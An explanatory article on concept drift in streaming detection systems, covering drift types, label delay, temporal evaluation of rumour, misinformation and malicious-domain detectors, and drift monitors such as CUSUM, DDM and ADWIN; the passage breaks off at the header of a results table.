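# Concept drift in streaming detection systems: adapting a detector when new patterns differ from its examples

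## What concept drift is and how a streaming detector works

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model judges, or in the correct answers for those data. A model learns patterns from past examples. When new data differ from those examples, the patterns become wrong or incomplete, and the model may make more mistakes. The problem matters most in streams, where items such as posts, emails or network connections keep arriving and the model must judge each one soon after it appears. Spam filters and fraud checks work on streams, as do systems that look for misinformation on social media, where a news event can change what people post about overnight.

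### One post through a detector

Suppose a three-week-old account posts a warning about a city's tap water, with a link to an article from the year before. The detector is the model that judges the post. It takes features as input, which are numbers or categories that describe the post. *Graph-based Rumour Detection for Social Media* (Nguyen, 2019) lists features that a system for Twitter can use, including the age of the account, sudden changes in its number of followers, emotional language in the tweet and the credibility of the linked source. Other features describe a relation between two things, such as the time between the article's publication and the tweet, or the difference between the tweet's style and the account's usual style.

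The detector uses these features to compute a score, for instance 0.83 on a scale where 1 means certainly false. This score is above the platform's threshold of 0.7, so the post goes to a human moderator. Two days later a fact-checker finds that the water is safe. The post now has a label ("rumour"), and the platform can use both to update the detector.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) divides this cycle into three steps. The system predicts when the item arrives. When the true label arrives, it diagnoses the prediction by computing the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was. Then it either updates the model or keeps the current one. The scheme puts change detection in a separate module from the model that predicts. Such a module is a drift monitor, a procedure that follows the stream, or the detector's record of errors, and raises an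 alarm when something has changed. Much of the literature calls it a "drift detector", which is easy to confuse with the detector itself. The drift monitor's alarm concerns the stream as a whole, not individual items like the tap-water post.

### What changes when a concept drifts

Write X for the features of an item and Y for its correct label. A concept is the joint distribution P(X,Y), meaning how often each combination of features and label occurs, during a period in which it stays stable. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define drift between two times t and u as a difference between the distributions at those times:

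P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y)

The joint distribution is P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), where P(X) describes which items arrive and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for an item with given features. Any drift changes at least one of these factors.

Virtual drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, after a new disease breaks out, medical claims may fill a stream that used to carry mostly politics. The drift does not change which claims are true, but the detector has few examples of medical claims. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes how a new event creates demand for information, false content fills the gap, and classifiers trained on older data do not cover that content. Many authors use "virtual drift" for any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes, and Webb and colleagues call the narrower case "pure covariate drift".

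Real drift is a change in P(Y|X). Gama and colleagues give the example of someone who reads property news while looking for a home, then buys one and starts planning a holiday. The articles are the same as before, but the relevant ones are now about holiday homes. In an invented misinformation example, a post claims in March that a manufacturer has recalled a batch of baby formula, which is false. In June the manufacturer does recall the batch, and the same sentence from the same account is true. A detector that learned in March to flag the sentence is now wrong, though the incoming posts may look no different. Real drift can also be local. Webb and colleagues point out that a new form of fraud changes the right label only for the transactions it affects, while older forms continue as before.

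The share of false items, P(Y), can also change, but Webb and colleagues note that it cannot do so unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too. In a made-up example, the phrase "doctors are hiding this" occurs in 20% of false posts and 5% of true ones, and 10% of all posts are false. By Bayes' rule, a post with the phrase has a 31% chance of being false. If a coordinated campaign raises the share of false posts to 30% and the phrase stays as common within each group, that chance rises to 63%. P(Y|X) has changed even though no claim's truth value has, because the phrase occurs in both true and false posts. P(X) has changed too, since the phrase now appears in 9.5% of posts instead of 6.5%. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) calls a change in both P(X) and P(Y|X) mixed drift.

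### How drift unfolds over time

Researchers also classify drifts by how they unfold over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) assigns each drift a start and an end point in the stream. In abrupt drift, the two points coincide, as when a disaster changes the subject of a stream within the hour.

In gradual drift the old and the new concept coexist for a while, and more and more items come from the new one. During the transition the stream is a mixture,

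P_now = (1 − f) × P_old + f × P_new,

where f rises from 0 to 1. (Webb and colleagues, whose formula this is, call it probabilistic drift and use "gradual" for any drift made of small steps.) Incremental drift has a single concept that keeps changing, without two distinct states to mix. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) draws the line in the same place: incremental drift is a smooth change in the parameters of one process that generates the data, whereas gradual drift involves two such processes side by side. The difference has practical weight. Halfway through a gradual drift, old examples still fit a good part of the stream. If the people behind a false health claim instead reword it slightly every week to get past a filter, then after half a year the old examples may fit none of it very well.

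A recurring concept disappears and later returns. Examples would be false claims about flu vaccines that return every autumn and claims of ballot fraud that return with every election. An operator can prepare for recurrences that follow the calendar, but not all of them do.

Gama and colleagues class a single odd post as an outlier, which requires no adaptation, rather than as drift. They consider telling outliers from drift one of the main difficulties for any adaptive system.

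A novel pattern is a kind of item unlike any example the detector has stored or been trained on. The term describes how an item relates to those examples, whereas the four types above describe how the distribution changes over time, so a novel pattern can arrive abruptly or gradually. A recurring concept has appeared in the stream before, but it will be new to a detector whose operator has discarded the old examples. When an entire class is new, such as a category of network attack with its own label, the literature calls this concept evolution. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, define it as the emergence of classes the model was not trained on. A detector with only two labels, rumour and not rumour, rarely encounters concept evolution in this strict sense, because a new kind of rumour is still labelled "rumour".

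### Late labels

Label delay is the time between an item's arrival and when its correct label becomes known. For the tap-water post, it was the two days before the fact-checker's verdict. Oliveira and colleagues distinguish immediate labels, which arrive before the next item, from delayed labels, which arrive later, and labels with infinite delay, which never arrive.

Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write and rate notes about posts, shows how long the delay can be. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 15.3 hours from a post to its first helpful note and a mean of 65.7 hours, so a minority of posts wait far longer than the rest. For notes on health, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours until somebody writes a note, and then about as long again until the raters settle on whether it is helpful.

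Many posts get no label. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify. They found that 84.4% had received no note and 3.3% carried a displayed one. Community Notes' rules also prohibit displaying a note that confirms a post is accurate, so a detector trained only on displayed notes would receive just one kind of label. A verdict can also be wrong. Wack and Warren cite an earlier study in which professional fact-checkers who rated the same 188 posts agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

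Faster checking would not remove all of the delay. *StreamSense* (2026), a paper on live video, observes that some labels cannot be decided until later evidence appears.

### Testing in time order

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles the examples, so a model may train on items from June and be tested on items from March. A detector in use cannot train on items from the future. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025), a study of misinformation detection, therefore attaches a date to every training article and tests the detector only on later ones.

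Prequential evaluation applies the same principle item by item. The detector predicts the label of each item first, and only afterwards does the item go into training. After t items the prequential error is the average loss so far:

E(t) = (1/t) × [loss(y_1, ŷ_1) + … + loss(y_t, ŷ_t)],

where y is the correct label and ŷ the predicted one. If labels come late, so do the terms of the sum. An average over the whole past also responds slowly. Take a detector that errs on 5% of its first 9,000 items and, after a drift, on 50% of the next 1,000. Its prequential error over all 10,000 items is 9.5%, which looks tolerable. Over the last 1,000 it is 50%.

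Restricting the average to recent items in this way is one use of a window, the set of recent items that a detector learns from or that a drift monitor compares. Gama and colleagues explain that a short window matches the current concept more closely and allows fast adaptation, but reduces accuracy in stable periods, when a longer window would offer more examples. Some systems shrink the window after an alarm and let it grow otherwise. Others keep every example and give older ones less weight. All of these methods are based on the assumption that recent examples are the relevant ones, which fails when an old concept returns.

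### What can go wrong with an alarm

A drift monitor can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or it can detect a real change too late or not at all. To count these errors, Cerqueira and colleagues set a maximum acceptable delay and accept any alarm that falls between the start of the drift and that many items after its end. If a gradual drift runs from item 10,000 to item 12,000 and the acceptable delay is 1,000 items, an alarm at item 12,600 counts as correct. If the only alarm comes at item 13,500, the drift counts as missed and the alarm as false. The rule can also allow a margin before the drift, for cases where an outside event foreshadows the change.

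Reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A monitor that waits for more data before raising an alarm is right more often, but the detector keeps making mistakes in the meantime. A monitor that raises alarms on too little data triggers unnecessary updates, and after enough of them its operators may stop trusting it.

Label delay is a further problem for monitors that track the detector's errors, because they cannot register a mistake until the label arrives. Monitors that track the incoming items don't need labels and can detect changes in P(X), but they miss a real drift like that of the baby-formula recall, in which the posts look the same and only the right answer differs.

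### Rumours as graphs

X can include a propagation graph as well as the text of a post. The graph represents how an item spreads. Its nodes are accounts, posts, links and hashtags, and its edges are the ties between them, such as an account writing a post or a post linking to an article. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic and Diverse Explanations for Streaming Rumour Graphs*, attach features to both nodes and edges and treat a rumour as one part of the larger graph. In one pattern from their paper, an account with 10,000 followers posts a link to a year-old article, and a friend of one day quickly retweets the post. Real graphs vary in size; *RumorGuard* (2026) shows one of 43 nodes for a single news item from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The survey *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (2025) reports that graph neural networks are widely used.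 These models combine information about each node with information about its neighbours.

The reason to use graphs is that a single signal can be misleading. Nguyen's 2019 report gives the example of emotional language, which is typical of rumours but also of honest news about tragedies. A sudden jump in followers may mean only that somebody has become popular. Nguyen's method first compares each feature of an account, post or link with its own history, and scores it by the share of past values that were at least as high as the present one. A low score is suspicious. For example, if 2 of 100 earlier retweet counts were at least as high as the latest, the score is 0.02. The method then looks for suspicious items that are connected, such as an unusual account whose unusual post links to an unusual article.

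A rumour with familiar wording can have a new propagation graph. Suppose the tap-water warning comes back a year later, word for word, but this time two hundred small accounts each post it separately and hardly anyone retweets it. A detector that uses only text has close matches in memory, but the pattern is new to a graph-based detector trained on rumours that spread from one popular account. A drift monitor that compares only vocabulary would miss this change, so whether P(X) has moved depends partly on what the designers include in X. Nguyen and colleagues use "concept drift" for this kind of novelty, where new rumour patterns differ from past examples. Their system relies on a separate detector to flag rumours, then explains them by retrieving similar past ones.

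### Ways to respond

Retraining changes the detector's parameters using newer data, either from scratch or by further training. Caching stores earlier results, models or sets of examples so that the system can reuse them instead of recomputing or relearning them. Exemplar replacement drops some of the past examples held in memory to make room for others. The system uses these examples to judge, explain or retrain on new items.

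## How much accuracy detectors lose over time, and why

The value of responding to drift depends on how much accuracy a detector loses if its operator does nothing. Published test scores were long a poor guide to this loss, because most researchers split their data into training and test sets at random. Rumours, for example, come in bursts, with many posts about one event within a few days, so a random split puts posts about the same event in both sets. The detector then scores well on events it has already seen in training, but in use it has to judge events that nobody has labelled yet.

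### Rumour posts split by date

Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, measured the difference on four standard collections, which are Twitter 15, Twitter 16, PHEME (tweets about nine breaking news events) and Weibo (posts in Chinese). They trained each model once on a random 70% of the posts and once on the earliest 70%. Each time they tested it on another 20%, using the latest posts in the second case. The table gives their results for BERT, an early pretrained language model. Macro F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are rumours) with recall (the share of rumours that the detector flags) and averages the result over the classes. A near-copy is a test post that differs from a training post by only a few words.

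| Dataset | Posts used | Macro F1, random split | Macro F1, split by date | Near-copies, random split | Near-copies, split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | about 740 | 87.9 | 52.9 | 23% | 2% |
| Twitter 16 | about 410 | 91.5 | 47.2 | 30% | 7% |
| PHEME | about 5,800 | 84.8 | 73.7 | 16% | 3% |
| Weibo | about 4,660 | 91.2 | 87.5 | 14% | 4% |

Guessing would score about 50, so on the two small Twitter collections almost nothing useful was left.

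Near-copies explain only a small part of the gap. With all 35 removed from the random Twitter 15 test set, BERT is still right on 102 of the remaining 114 posts, or 89%, compared with 57% on the split by date. Most of the random split's advantage must come from looser overlap, such as names and phrases that belong to the same event. When Mu and colleagues held out one whole PHEME event at a time, whatever its date, BERT scored 70.7, even lower than on the split by date. Unfamiliar events therefore seem to reduce accuracy more than the passage of time itself does.

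In Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from different periods, so with a random split a detector can use any word that dates a post as a clue to its label. This may have inflated the random-split scores, and the losses on these datasets do not predict how much accuracy a detector would lose in use.

### Comments, profiles and images

The text of a rumour is closely tied to its event, so other information about the post might stay useful for longer. Mu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, tested models that also use comments, author profiles or images, on five datasets. On Twitter 15, the accuracy of Bi-GCN, a graph neural network that follows the comments under a post, was 83.8% with a random split and 41.5% with a split by date. This version of the task has four classes, and guessing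 gets 24%. The accuracy of H-Trans, which processes a post together with its comments, barely changed between the two splits on Weibo 16, from 95.5% to 94.6%, but fell from 95.9% to 85.0% on Weibo 20.

They then removed the original post and gave H-Trans only the comments. It still reached 93.8% on Weibo 16 with the split by date. Comments under false rumours contained many words such as "false" and "really?", so the model had probably learned to detect commenters' doubts. The way people express doubt may change more slowly than topics do, but this signal depends on comments, and posts in Weibo 16 have 804 on average. A detector that must judge a post within minutes has few comments to use. The non-rumours also came from mainstream media accounts, whose comments are likely to be different anyway.

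### New content or changed class shares

Stepanova and Ross (2023), in *Temporal Generalizability in Multimodal Misinformation Detection*, found smaller losses on r/Fakeddit, about 660,000 Reddit posts from 2008 to 2019, each with a title and an image. With a random split, their detector had a macro F1 of 0.85 for separating true posts from false ones and 0.60 for a finer task with six classes. When they trained it on posts up to April 2019 and tested it on posts from July to November, the scores fell to 0.78 and 0.52. The training set was about a thousand times larger than that of Twitter 15, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

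The detector did worse in a longer test. It was trained on posts up to May 2017 and tested on five consecutive periods of about five months each. Its accuracy at telling true posts from false ones was 82% and 79% in the first two periods, then 48%, 48% and 40%. Accuracy dropped sharply about 450 days after the training data ended, rather than declining steadily.

The subjects of the posts had changed, but so had the share of false posts, which fell from 76% in the first period to 31% in the last. Stepanova and Ross isolated the effect of content by rebalancing the test sets so that every period had the same class shares. Accuracy still fell, from 60% to 42%. They isolated the effect of class shares with a dummy classifier that ignored the posts and guessed from the shares in the training data. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 47%, so both causes contributed. In the six-class task, accuracy on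 the rebalanced sets was poor from the start and did not get worse, so they attributed the drop in that task mostly to class shares.

Recall for false posts depends only on the false posts, so it stays the same when their share changes, and a fall in recall suggests new content. Precision depends on both false and true posts, so it can fall when only the share changes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If 760 of 1,000 posts are false, it flags 608 false posts and 48 true ones, a precision of 93%. If only 310 are false, it flags 248 false posts and 138 true ones, and precision drops to 64%, even though its error rate on each kind of post is unchanged. When only the share has changed, an operator may only need to move the threshold. A fall in recall is more likely to require new examples.

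Changes in class proportions do not explain the losses on the Twitter data. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras also split the data by date while keeping the proportions equal, and BERT scored 52.8 on Twitter 15, almost the same as without that control. On Reddit, it is unclear how much the proportions really changed. Every post takes its label from its subreddit, and Stepanova and Ross could not tell whether the change came from Reddit or from how the dataset's creators had sampled it.

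### News articles over six years

*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduces misinfo-general, a benchmark that separates more kinds of change. It contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. Each article is labelled reliable or unreliable based on its publisher's rating on the site Media Bias/Fact Check. Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, DeBERTa-v3, while withholding one kind of article at a time, then tested it on that kind. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 means guessing and 1 means no errors.

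| Withheld from training | Score on familiar kinds | Score on the withheld kind |
|---|---|---|
| All other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

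Time alone lowered scores less than a change in the type of publisher did. A model trained on articles from 2020 scored 0.47 on articles from that year and 0.45 on articles from 2022. Much of the loss across years comes from 2017 articles, on which models trained on any other year scored between 0.26 and 0.34. Verhoeven and colleagues observe that the scores correlate closely with the number of publishers the training and test years share.

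The pandemic caused no loss of accuracy, which is surprising given the results on the rumour benchmarks. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to established publishers writing about COVID-19 much as they had written about everything else. The test was also easier than a real outbreak, because the training data included other articles from the pandemic years. Each article takes its label from its publisher, so a detector can succeed by recognising types of publisher from their style, which it can't do with anonymous rumours on Twitter.

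Part of the loss on new publishers comes from narrow training data. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on only the largest publisher of each class, the performance gap between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.10 to about 0.50, even though the training set still held hundreds of thousands of articles.

### Language models and recent events

Large language models learn from far more text than any of these detectors and can judge a claim without special training on rumours, but their training data also end at some date, the knowledge cutoff. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 6,000 claims, most of them from fact-checking sites. GPT-4o correctly judged 70.07% of claims from before 2024 and 48.74% of claims from 2025. Some of this loss may be due to caution, because the models could answer "Unknown". GPT-4o did so for 17% of all claims and 32% of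 those about reported events.

The effect also occurs outside fact-checking. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that the web text used to train language models keeps shifting in vocabulary, subject and style. Models do steadily worse as the gap between their training and test dates grows, and the decline is greater on later text than on earlier text.

More recent models have trouble with fresh news too. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025, with evidence from different dates around each event. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 72.4%. Models were worse at judging whether a claim would prove true when all their evidence was at least three days older than the event. *LiveFact* has no matching set of old claims, so it does not measure how much of the difficulty is due to drift.

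Language models still lose accuracy over time, as older detectors did. GPT-4o lost 21 points, compared with BERT's 11 on PHEME and 35 on Twitter 15. A newer model's training data will include the events of 2025, but the model will have the same problem with events after its own cutoff. How much accuracy the models of late 2026 lose is still an open question. Access to current evidence reduces the loss.

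High scores on older data are weak evidence that drift is no longer a problem. On a sample from misinfo-general, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the fine-tuned detector. Verhoeven and colleagues warn against interpreting the higher score as better generalisation, because the reasoning model often referred to publishers whose reputation it already knew.

Training cutoffs are also hard to determine. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the dates developers declare can differ from measured dates by months or years, and that one model can have several partial cutoffs. A comparison of claims from before and after a cutoff may therefore put some claims in the wrong group. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese fact-checking, found that only one model, Yi-large, consistently mentioned its cutoff. A model that does not account for its cutoff may give a confident verdict on an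 event missing from its training data.

### Nine years of malicious domains

Network security has longer records than misinformation research. Some malware uses a domain generation algorithm to produce many domain names, through which infected computers can reach the attacker's server. Blocking individual names does not stop the malware, so a detector has to recognise such names, often from their spelling alone. The labels are unusually good because researchers can reverse-engineer an algorithm and list the names it produces.

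For *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected 149 million malicious domain names from 2017 to 2025, and 49 million harmless ones from lists of popular websites. They trained three existing detectors separately on each year's data and tested them on every later year. The longer the gap, the more malicious names the detectors missed. Even detectors trained on 2023 data, which began with low error rates, deteriorated quickly within one or two years. Lee and colleagues explain that the detectors learn the spelling patterns of the name-generating algorithms active at the time, and these patterns lose their value when malware authors write new algorithms.

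In a second test, Lee and colleagues trained detectors on data from 2017 to 2019 and left them unchanged. The table compares MIT, a detector from 2016, with the detector they designed, which has the same name as their paper.

| Test year | MIT: malicious names missed | MIT: harmless names flagged | DRIFT: malicious names missed | DRIFT: harmless names flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
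| 2023 | 8.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 2024 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| 2025 | 10.6% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 9.7% |

False alarms rose little until 2023 and then more than doubled in a single year, but the data also changed around that time. The number of algorithm families jumped from 81 to 148 in 2024, after growing by only 23 in the previous six years. One of the two lists of popular websites ended in 2022, and the number of harmless entries added per year fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024. Some of the rise in false alarms may therefore be due to record-keeping. The detectors trained on 2023 data also faced the sharpest change in the series right after training, so "one or two years" applies to them and not to detectors in general. As on Reddit, the date of the training data is a weaker guide to the loss in accuracy than what has arrived since.

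False alarms also help to separate the causes, because an unchanged detector's false alarm rate can rise only if the harmless names change. About a third of the entries on a list of the million most popular sites change within a year, and the newcomers include acronyms and romanised Chinese names that look random to a detector used to English. Between 2020 and 2025, the MIT detector's false alarm rate rose by 4.8 percentage points and its miss rate by 3.6, so much of the lost accuracy came from changes in harmless names rather than evasion by attackers.

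### Adversaries who respond to detection

Adversaries change their behaviour because a detector catches them, whereas new events and shifting class shares would occur even if nobody knew the detector existed. Lee and colleagues found pronounceable names such as "vutotoid" among the later malicious domains. These names fall between the older random-looking names and ordinary ones, and seem designed to pass as harmless.

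Language models have made this kind of change easy in misinformation. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that keep a claim's deceptive meaning but change its style, sentiment or signs of credibility. Some attacks use feedback from a fact-checking system to revise the text until it passes. Others add comments or imitate how genuine posts spread, so attackers could also target the comments that kept H-Trans accurate on Weibo 16.

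Rewording a false claim at first changes P(X). But if many false posts adopt the sober tone of news reports, that tone becomes weaker evidence that a post is true, so P(Y|X) changes for honest posts too. Adversarial drift can also do more harm than ordinary drift of the same size, because ordinary news changes in all directions, while an adversary looks for a change that the detector handles badly. Altering a few words may be enough to fool it.

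No one knows how much accuracy misinformation detectors lose to deliberate evasion. Later posts in the datasets differ from earlier ones, but the datasets don't record why, and none of the misinformation studies that split their data by date separated evasion from ordinary change.

### Features meant to stay stable

When topics and wording change, a detector might rely on features that stay the same. *FakeSpotter* is based on the idea that misleading texts persuade people in much the same ways whatever their subject. A language model, GPT-4o mini, scores each text on 19 dimensions, such as emotional language, a secretive enemy, internal contradictions and the confusion of correlation with causation. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then turns the scores into a risk estimate. A good argument for this approach is that removing the emotion and the enemy from a false story may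 get it past the detector but will probably also make it spread less.

The evidence so far does not test that argument. The detector's macro F1 was 0.788 for short texts and 0.793 for long ones, and it missed about a fifth of the false texts and flagged about a fifth of the true ones. But the 764 texts were split at random, so the result covers no later period, and the same subjects could occur in training and testing. The 19 dimensions are also not all independent of content. One is GPT-4o mini's overall judgement of whether the text is false or misleading, and it carries the third-largest weight for long texts. That judgement may draw on what the model learned about the subject in training, in which case it is limited by a training cutoff, like any other language model's. *FakeSpotter* does not claim that the dimensions hold for every form of misinformation.

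Lee and colleagues tested their features over time. Before training DRIFT to detect anything, they had it fill in missing parts of domain names, restore names whose parts they had shuffled, and tell intact names from shuffled ones, so that it would learn how names are built in general and not just the patterns of particular algorithms. Over the six test years its F1 score was 0.965, compared with 0.956 for the same model without this preparation and 0.962 for the best of ten competitors. Its miss rate stayed below 7%, but its false alarm rate almost tripled and ended above that of the older MIT detector. On 83 algorithm families absent from the training data, it missed 14.4% of names, compared with about 5% overall. Its features still drifted, but less than those of the other detectors, mainly for malicious names.

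Even a detector with a perfect record over those years could fail against a new tactic, because past data contain only the tactics people used against the detectors of the time. A feature can look stable for years because nobody has a reason to change it, but once a detector relies on it, people who want to evade the detector have a reason. In *FakeSpotter*, the strongest sign that a short text is accurate is that it cites references for its claims, but someone writing a false post can add two plausible links in a minute. Neither study included an adversary who knew the features and tried to get around them.

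## Detecting drift from a detector's errors

When labels arrive, the plainest sign of drift is that the detector makes more mistakes than it used to. A monitor for this sign receives one number per labelled item, 1 if the detector was wrong and 0 if it was right, so it works with any model and any kind of item. It has to distinguish a real increase in errors from chance variation, early enough to be useful. For example, a detector with a steady error rate of 10% makes ten mistakes per hundred items on average, but about 7% of the time it makes fifteen or more.

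Three well-known monitors can be compared using a detector that misclassifies 10% of items until a drift raises the rate to 30%. The calculations use expected values, as if the detector misclassified exactly 30 of every 100 items after the drift, so real alarms would come somewhat earlier or later.

### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) in 1954 for industrial quality control. The older Shewhart chart compares only the latest measurement or batch with a limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) presents Page's test as a remedy for the information lost by ignoring earlier data, because it adds up evidence from one item to the next.

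The evidence from an item is the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the outcome is after the change, divided by how probable it was before. In the example an error is three times as probable after the drift, so it adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. A correct judgement is a little less probable than before, so it adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives the rule for the running total W:

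W_new = max(0, W_old + ln(P_after / P_before))

The test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Starting from zero, the sequence error, correct, correct, error takes W to 1.10, 0.85, 0.60 and 1.69. While the error rate is 10%, W falls by an average of 0.12 per item and stays close to zero. At 30%, it rises by an average of 0.15 per item, so with b = 5 the alarm comes about 33 items after the drift.

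The reset at zero is essential because it keeps a long stable period from delaying detection. Without it, 10,000 stable items would push the total down to about −1,160, and it would then take about 7,600 items at the higher error rate to bring the total back to zero.

Raising b from 5 to 8 increases the delay before the alarm from 33 to about 52 items, but makes false alarms roughly twenty times rarer. In general, the delay grows in proportion to b, while the average time between false alarms grows exponentially. Page found the rule by heuristic reasoning. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his later proof, from 1971, that when false alarms are rare, Page's test has close to the shortest worst-case delay possible for any test with the same average time to a false alarm.

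The proof assumes that both distributions are known. An operator can measure the old error rate but has to guess the new one. If the drift in the example raises errors to only 15%, the total still falls by 0.05 per item on average, and any alarm would be due to chance. The test tuned for 30% cannot reliably detect a new rate below about 19%. The Page-Hinkley test, a common variant, doesn't require this guess. It adds up how far each value lies above the running average, minus a small allowance that the operator sets.

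### DDM and the weight of a long history

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004, specifically for models that learn from a stream. It needs no guess about the new error rate. After n labelled items with an error rate p, DDM computes the standard deviation

s = sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

In a stable concept p should fall or level off as the model learns, and s shrinks as n grows. DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s at the moment when their sum was lowest. It then has two levels:

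- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- Alarm: p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

DDM starts storing incoming items at the warning. At the alarm, it discards the old model and trains a new one on only the stored items. If the error rate drops back below the warning level before the alarm, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

After 400 items with an error rate of 10%, s is 0.015, the warning level is 0.130 and the alarm level is 0.145. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, p + s passes the warning level after 32 more items and the alarm level after 70. The new model therefore starts from the 39 or so examples collected between the warning and the alarm. That may be enough for a simple model with two or three features, but it is very few for a rumour detector.

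If the stable period lasts 10,000 items instead, s shrinks to 0.003 and the alarm level to 0.109. Despite the lower alarm level, the alarm takes about 310 labelled items to trigger, because p is an average over the whole history. To trigger the alarm, p has to rise by roughly two standard deviations. That distance shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n), while the influence of each new item on p shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The delay in this example is therefore about 3 × sqrt(n) items, or about 3,000 after a million stable items.

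The original experiments could not show this because Gama, Medas and colleagues used eight artificial streams in which the concept changed every 1,000 items, so DDM never built up a long history. They also ran DDM on census data from a single point in time, where the concept should be stable, and it raised no alarm. One dataset with one kind of model is weak evidence of robustness, and the formulas can produce false alarms when a detector is accurate. If a detector errs on 2% of items, there is a 55% chance that its first 30 judgements are all correct. p_min and s_min are then both zero, and the next error sets off the alarm.

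Later methods fix some of these problems. Khan and Sadaoui explain that RDDM drops outdated items from DDM's statistics during long concepts. EDDM counts the items between consecutive errors, which should make it more sensitive to slow changes, but they add that noise easily causes it to make mistakes.

### ADWIN and its adjustable window

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a method that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. It keeps a window of recent errors and correct judgements. After each new item it considers the ways of splitting the window into an older part with n_0 items and a newer part with n_1. It raises an alarm if the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

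ε = sqrt((1/2m) · ln(4n/δ)), where 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1.

Here n is the length of the whole window, and δ is a small number the operator chooses to limit false alarms. With two halves of 500 items and δ = 0.002, m is 250 and ε is about 0.17. A rise from 10% to 30% between the halves exceeds this threshold, but a rise from 10% to 25% does not.

When a split exceeds the threshold, ADWIN drops the oldest items and tests again, repeating until no split exceeds it. Otherwise the window keeps growing, so nobody has to choose its length in advance. Shrinking the window doesn't remove every old item. In the example, the formula implies that about 280 remain once 500 items from the new concept have arrived, because a group that small no longer differs significantly from the rest.

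Bifet and Gavaldà proved two guarantees for ADWIN. As long as the true error rate stays constant, the probability that ADWIN cuts the window at any one step is at most δ. If the true error rates of an older and a newer part of the window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN drops at least the older part with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Because the first guarantee applies to each step separately, δ = 0.002 would permit 20 false alarms over 10,000 items, although in practice there are far fewer because the bound is conservative. Both guarantees also assume that errors are independent of each other. A detector that misjudges one post about an event will probably misjudge others in the same burst, so a stream of rumours can produce runs of errors that violate this assumption.

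The table gives the number of labelled items between the drift and the alarm in the example.

| Stable items before the drift | Cumulative sum (b = 5) | DDM | ADWIN (δ = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33 | 70 | about 320 |
| 10,000 | 33 | about 310 | about 215 |

A longer history makes DDM react later because it averages the new items together with the old ones. ADWIN reacts sooner because it compares the two, and a longer older part makes that comparison more precise. The table does not rank the detectors, because the three settings allow different numbers of false alarms and the cumulative-sum test had the correct new error rate built in. Bifet and Gavaldà also give a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors, and ADWIN reacts sooner with that threshold than it does here.

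### Fifteen methods on eight streams

Khan and Sadaoui's June 2026 evaluation covers 15 methods, including ADWIN, RDDM and EDDM but not the original DDM or the cumulative-sum test. Four are ensembles, which combine several models and adapt by reweighting or replacing them. One method, D3, compares the items themselves and needs no labels.

Six of the streams are artificial, with 40,000 items and three drifts each. The drifts are abrupt in three of these streams and take 1,000 items each in the other three. The two real streams contain electricity prices from Australia and network traffic with attacks, and nobody knows where their drifts occur. After an alarm, the system retrained its model on the most recent items. The table shows the AUC for one of the two models, a Hoeffding tree, which is a decision tree that grows as items arrive. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random positive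 item a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.

| Method | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
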